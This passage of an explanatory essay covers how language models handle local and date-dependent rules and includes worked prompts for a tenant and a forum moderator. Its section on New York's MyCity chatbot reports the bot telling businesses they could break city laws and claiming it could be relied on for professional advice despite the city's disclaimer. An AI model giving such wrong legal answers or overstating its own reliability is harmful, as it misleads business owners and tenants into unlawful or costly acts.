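The model's chance of answering correctly from memory, m, is close to zero for a small town's inspection rule, so even a mediocre web page is worth following. For California's deposit deadline, m might be 0.95. A copy of the statute would still be a better source than the model's memory, but following an anonymous landlord blog that is right 80% of the time would make the answers worse.

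Pham and Tran gave models the same questions with correct and incorrect supporting facts. Methods that followed the supplied facts did well when the facts were correct and very badly when they were wrong. With an ordinary prompt containing a wrong fact, models got only 8% to 12% of answers right on questions they could answer correctly without help. The size of the disagreement between a model's memory and the supplied text could be used to detect a conflict, but not to determine which side was right. Someone has to supply that information, for example by stating that a passage comes from the legislature's own website.

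Search results added to the prompt may disagree. *Task Matters* cites research showing that models tend to favour the answer that more of the documents support. If a search for deposit rules finds three pages about California and one about Texas, the frequency of Californian text on the web can influence the answer through the prompt as well as through training.

### Outdated and overlapping rules

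A page can be authentic, official and about the right place, yet describe a law that no longer applies. *Vietnamese Legal Ontology* (2026) checked 78,361 published answers to legal questions in Vietnam and found that 36% cited at least one law no longer in force. Most of these answers were correct when written. Among answers published in 2026, the share was already 16%. When a model retrieves such an answer through search, nothing in the wording indicates that the law has since changed.

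*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tested models on 312 questions about German law whose answers depend on the date. In one, a tenant objects by email to a notice of termination in February 2025. The objection is valid because the law, which had required a hand-signed letter, changed on 1 January to allow email. Models without search often applied the old rule to cases like this one. Models can also make the opposite mistake and apply today's rule to an event that predates it.

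Web search did not reliably improve answers, and it tended to push models towards the newest version of a law even when an older one governed the case. A more dependable method took the date of the events from the question and searched only the versions of the law in force on that date. It improved results on all three types of question. Using the right date matters in a deposit dispute, for example, which may reach court a year after the tenant moved out.

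How much it helps to supply the right version of a law depends on what changed. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test based on Thai law, compared answers based on the text in force at the time with answers based on the current text. The historical text improved the legal reasoning, but it raised agreement with the correct outcome by only 1.6 percentage points where the law had been amended and 4.5 points where it had been repealed. Many amendments don't affect the result of a particular case, but a changed deadline can decide it.

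A model can also keep giving answers based on old law long after its training data should include the new law. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested three AI systems on contract law. They correctly answered 80% to 100% of questions about long-established principles. On ten questions about a 2018 amendment and related cases, ChatGPT got seven right, Perplexity six and Meta AI five. Ten questions are too few to rank the systems. The amendment was years old, so training data that ended too early can't explain the errors. The training data may contain more text about the earlier law, written over decades, than about the amendment.

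Telling a model when a rule stopped applying helps. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites earlier research which found that outdated documents could make models abandon correct answers, and that an explicit end date reduced the problem for larger models. The paper also cites a test in which models had to apply amendments to a statute. They produced exactly the right text in 50% of cases with one amendment and 21% with several in a row. A tenant is therefore better off pasting the statute as it now reads than the old statute and the bill that changed it.

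Adding rules to the prompt can create a different problem, because several may apply to the same apartment. Peskoff and colleagues point out that state statutes, county ordinances and city codes interact, and that it is often unclear which one controls. That can depend on the subject and on how much power the state gives its cities. A model given a city's complete housing code could quote it accurately and still be wrong if a state law overrides it.

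### New York City's MyCity chatbot

In October 2023, New York City launched a chatbot on its MyCity website to answer business owners' questions about local rules. The Mayor's Office announcement, *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use*, promised trusted information from more than 2,000 of the city's business web pages. The chatbot, which ran on Microsoft's AI service, should have avoided the most common problems with local questions because it served only one city and had that city's official documents.

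The Markup's *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law* (2026), which republishes a March 2024 investigation, reports that a city chatbot gave reporters wrong answers about some of the city's basic rules. It told them that landlords did not have to accept tenants who pay with housing vouchers, although the city bans such discrimination, with a minor exception for small buildings. Ten staff members asked the same question and all got the same wrong answer, but another reporter had once got the right one. The chatbot also wrongly said that restaurants could refuse cash, which the city had banned in 2020, and that employers could take a share of workers' tips.

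Rosalind Black, a housing director at a legal aid organisation, tested the chatbot herself. It told her that landlords could lock tenants out and that there was no limit on residential rents. Both answers were wrong. The city has many rent-stabilised apartments, and landlords there can't lock out anyone who has lived in a home for 30 days. Liu and colleagues also cite reports that the chatbot told businesses they could fire workers who complained of harassment.

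The city left the chatbot online, Offenhartz reported for the Associated Press in *New York City's AI chatbot* (2024). Mayor Eric Adams promised to fix the problems, and the city added a warning not to treat the answers as legal or professional advice. According to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024), reporters then asked the chatbot whether they could use it for professional business advice, and it answered that they could.

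More than a year later, when the chatbot also covered general city services, the city's auditors still found inconsistent answers. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) describes how the chatbot first said it had no information about business trash disposal, then gave a detailed answer when the auditors asked again. It gave no useful answer to a question about summer camps for a "kid 5 year old" but answered in detail when the auditors wrote "5 year old kid". Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the answer. The auditors warned that these inconsistencies could put people with learning disabilities or limited English at a disadvantage.

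The city's technology office claimed that more than 95% of the chatbot's responses were accurate, but the city's auditors recalculated the figure using all the questions asked and got 84.8% to 92.7% for August 2025. Users rated the answers to 70 of more than 2,200 questions in July and August, and 50 of those ratings were negative. The auditors reported that 71% of ratings were negative, while the office reported that about 2% of all responses were rated negatively. Neither figure measures accuracy, because most people didn't rate the answer and those who did may not have known whether it was correct.

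Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" in January 2026 and included it among his planned budget cuts. He put its cost at around half a million dollars. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the city had taken it down by 4 February.

The public evidence doesn't show which step caused the errors. The right page may have been missing from the 2,000, the search may have failed to find it, or the model may have had the page and still answered wrongly. The sensitivity to small changes in wording makes a search failure plausible for some questions. The answers about vouchers and cash would also have been right in many other American cities, as one would expect if the model had no relevant page and fell back on the most common rule. The city could have tested this by supplying the correct page for each failed question, as Liu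 and colleagues did. Instead, its warning left business owners to check the answers themselves.

### Communities with unwritten or disputed rules

Unlike New York's rule on vouchers, a gardening forum's practice on links may not be written down. In *Decoding the Rule Book*, adding the posted rules did not improve ChatGPT's performance. Past decisions are stronger context because they show how moderators apply the rules. If the moderators removed five links from new members and approved four from people who regularly answered questions, a model can infer a distinction that isn't in the rule.

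The choice of examples then matters. A moderator who picks the nine cases she remembers best may present her own view as the forum's. If moderators were stricter with members who wrote in African American English, the examples would also give the model a local precedent for a bias it may already have.

Local context can't produce a single correct answer if the community disagrees. Suppose ten moderators look at the seed-shop link and six would approve it. A model that recommends approval will match a randomly chosen moderator 60% of the time, and no prediction can do better. This may partly explain why the models in Alipour and colleagues' study did hardly better than guessing on disputed cases. The model would be more useful if it reported the split and described what each side relied on, so that the moderators could settle the rule.

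Detailed files in the prompt can correct a model's mistakes about population or bus routes, but recommending one plot for the clinic still requires choosing between priorities that residents may disagree about.

### Two worked prompts

Suppose a tenant's one-year lease in Austin has just ended. She could use the left column of the table, read from top to bottom, as a prompt.

| Text in the prompt | Failure it addresses |
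|---|---|
| "I rented an apartment in Austin, Texas." | Knowledge not tied to a place. It makes California's 21 days a much less likely answer. |
| "My lease began on 1 November 2025. I moved out on 31 October 2026 and gave my landlord my new address in writing that day." | Knowledge not tied to a date or circumstance. The dates determine which version of the law applies, and the written address meets a condition in the Texas statute. |
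| "This is the current Texas law on deposits, copied today from the legislature's website:" followed by the full text | Missing knowledge, or knowledge the model can't recall. The source and date also give it a reason to trust the text over older pages. |
| "Base your answer on this text, even if you remember a different rule. If it doesn't settle the question, tell me what is missing." | Conflict with parametric knowledge, and the risk that the model fills a gap with a guess. |
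| "By what date did my landlord have to return the deposit? Quote the sentence you used." | Errors of comprehension, which she can now check for herself. |

The correct date is 30 November 2026. A model that applied California's deadline would give 21 November. The prompt does not address skewed judgment, but that hardly matters for a date. It would matter if the tenant also asked whether scratches on the floor were ordinary wear, because a model might judge her account differently depending on how she writes.

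The moderator's prompt needs more material, since the written rule settles less.

| Item in the prompt | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| The forum's name and purpose, and the current wording of its rule on self-promotion | Missing knowledge. The model has probably never learned a small forum's rules. |
| "Follow this forum's own practice, even where similar forums do something else." | Knowledge not tied to a place. Without this, the model may apply the most common practice among forums. |
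| Ten recent decisions about links, chosen at random, with the reasons and any disagreement among moderators | Missing knowledge of unwritten practice. Random choice keeps one moderator from selecting only the cases she agrees with. |
| The post, the conversation around it, and how often the member has answered questions or posted links | Missing facts about the case, which a model can't judge from the comment alone. |
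| "Recommend approval or removal and name the most similar past decision. If the decisions conflict, describe the conflict and leave the choice to us." | Disagreement within the community, which a confident recommendation would hide. |

The moderator can't rely on another instruction to correct the model's skewed judgment, because naming the dialect in the prompt did not remove the bias in Kondapally and colleagues' tests. She can check for bias by submitting the same material again in a new conversation, changing only the member's post, which she rewrites in standard English. Because answers can vary by chance, she should repeat both versions several times. If the model recommends removal more often for the original wording, she should decide the case without the model.
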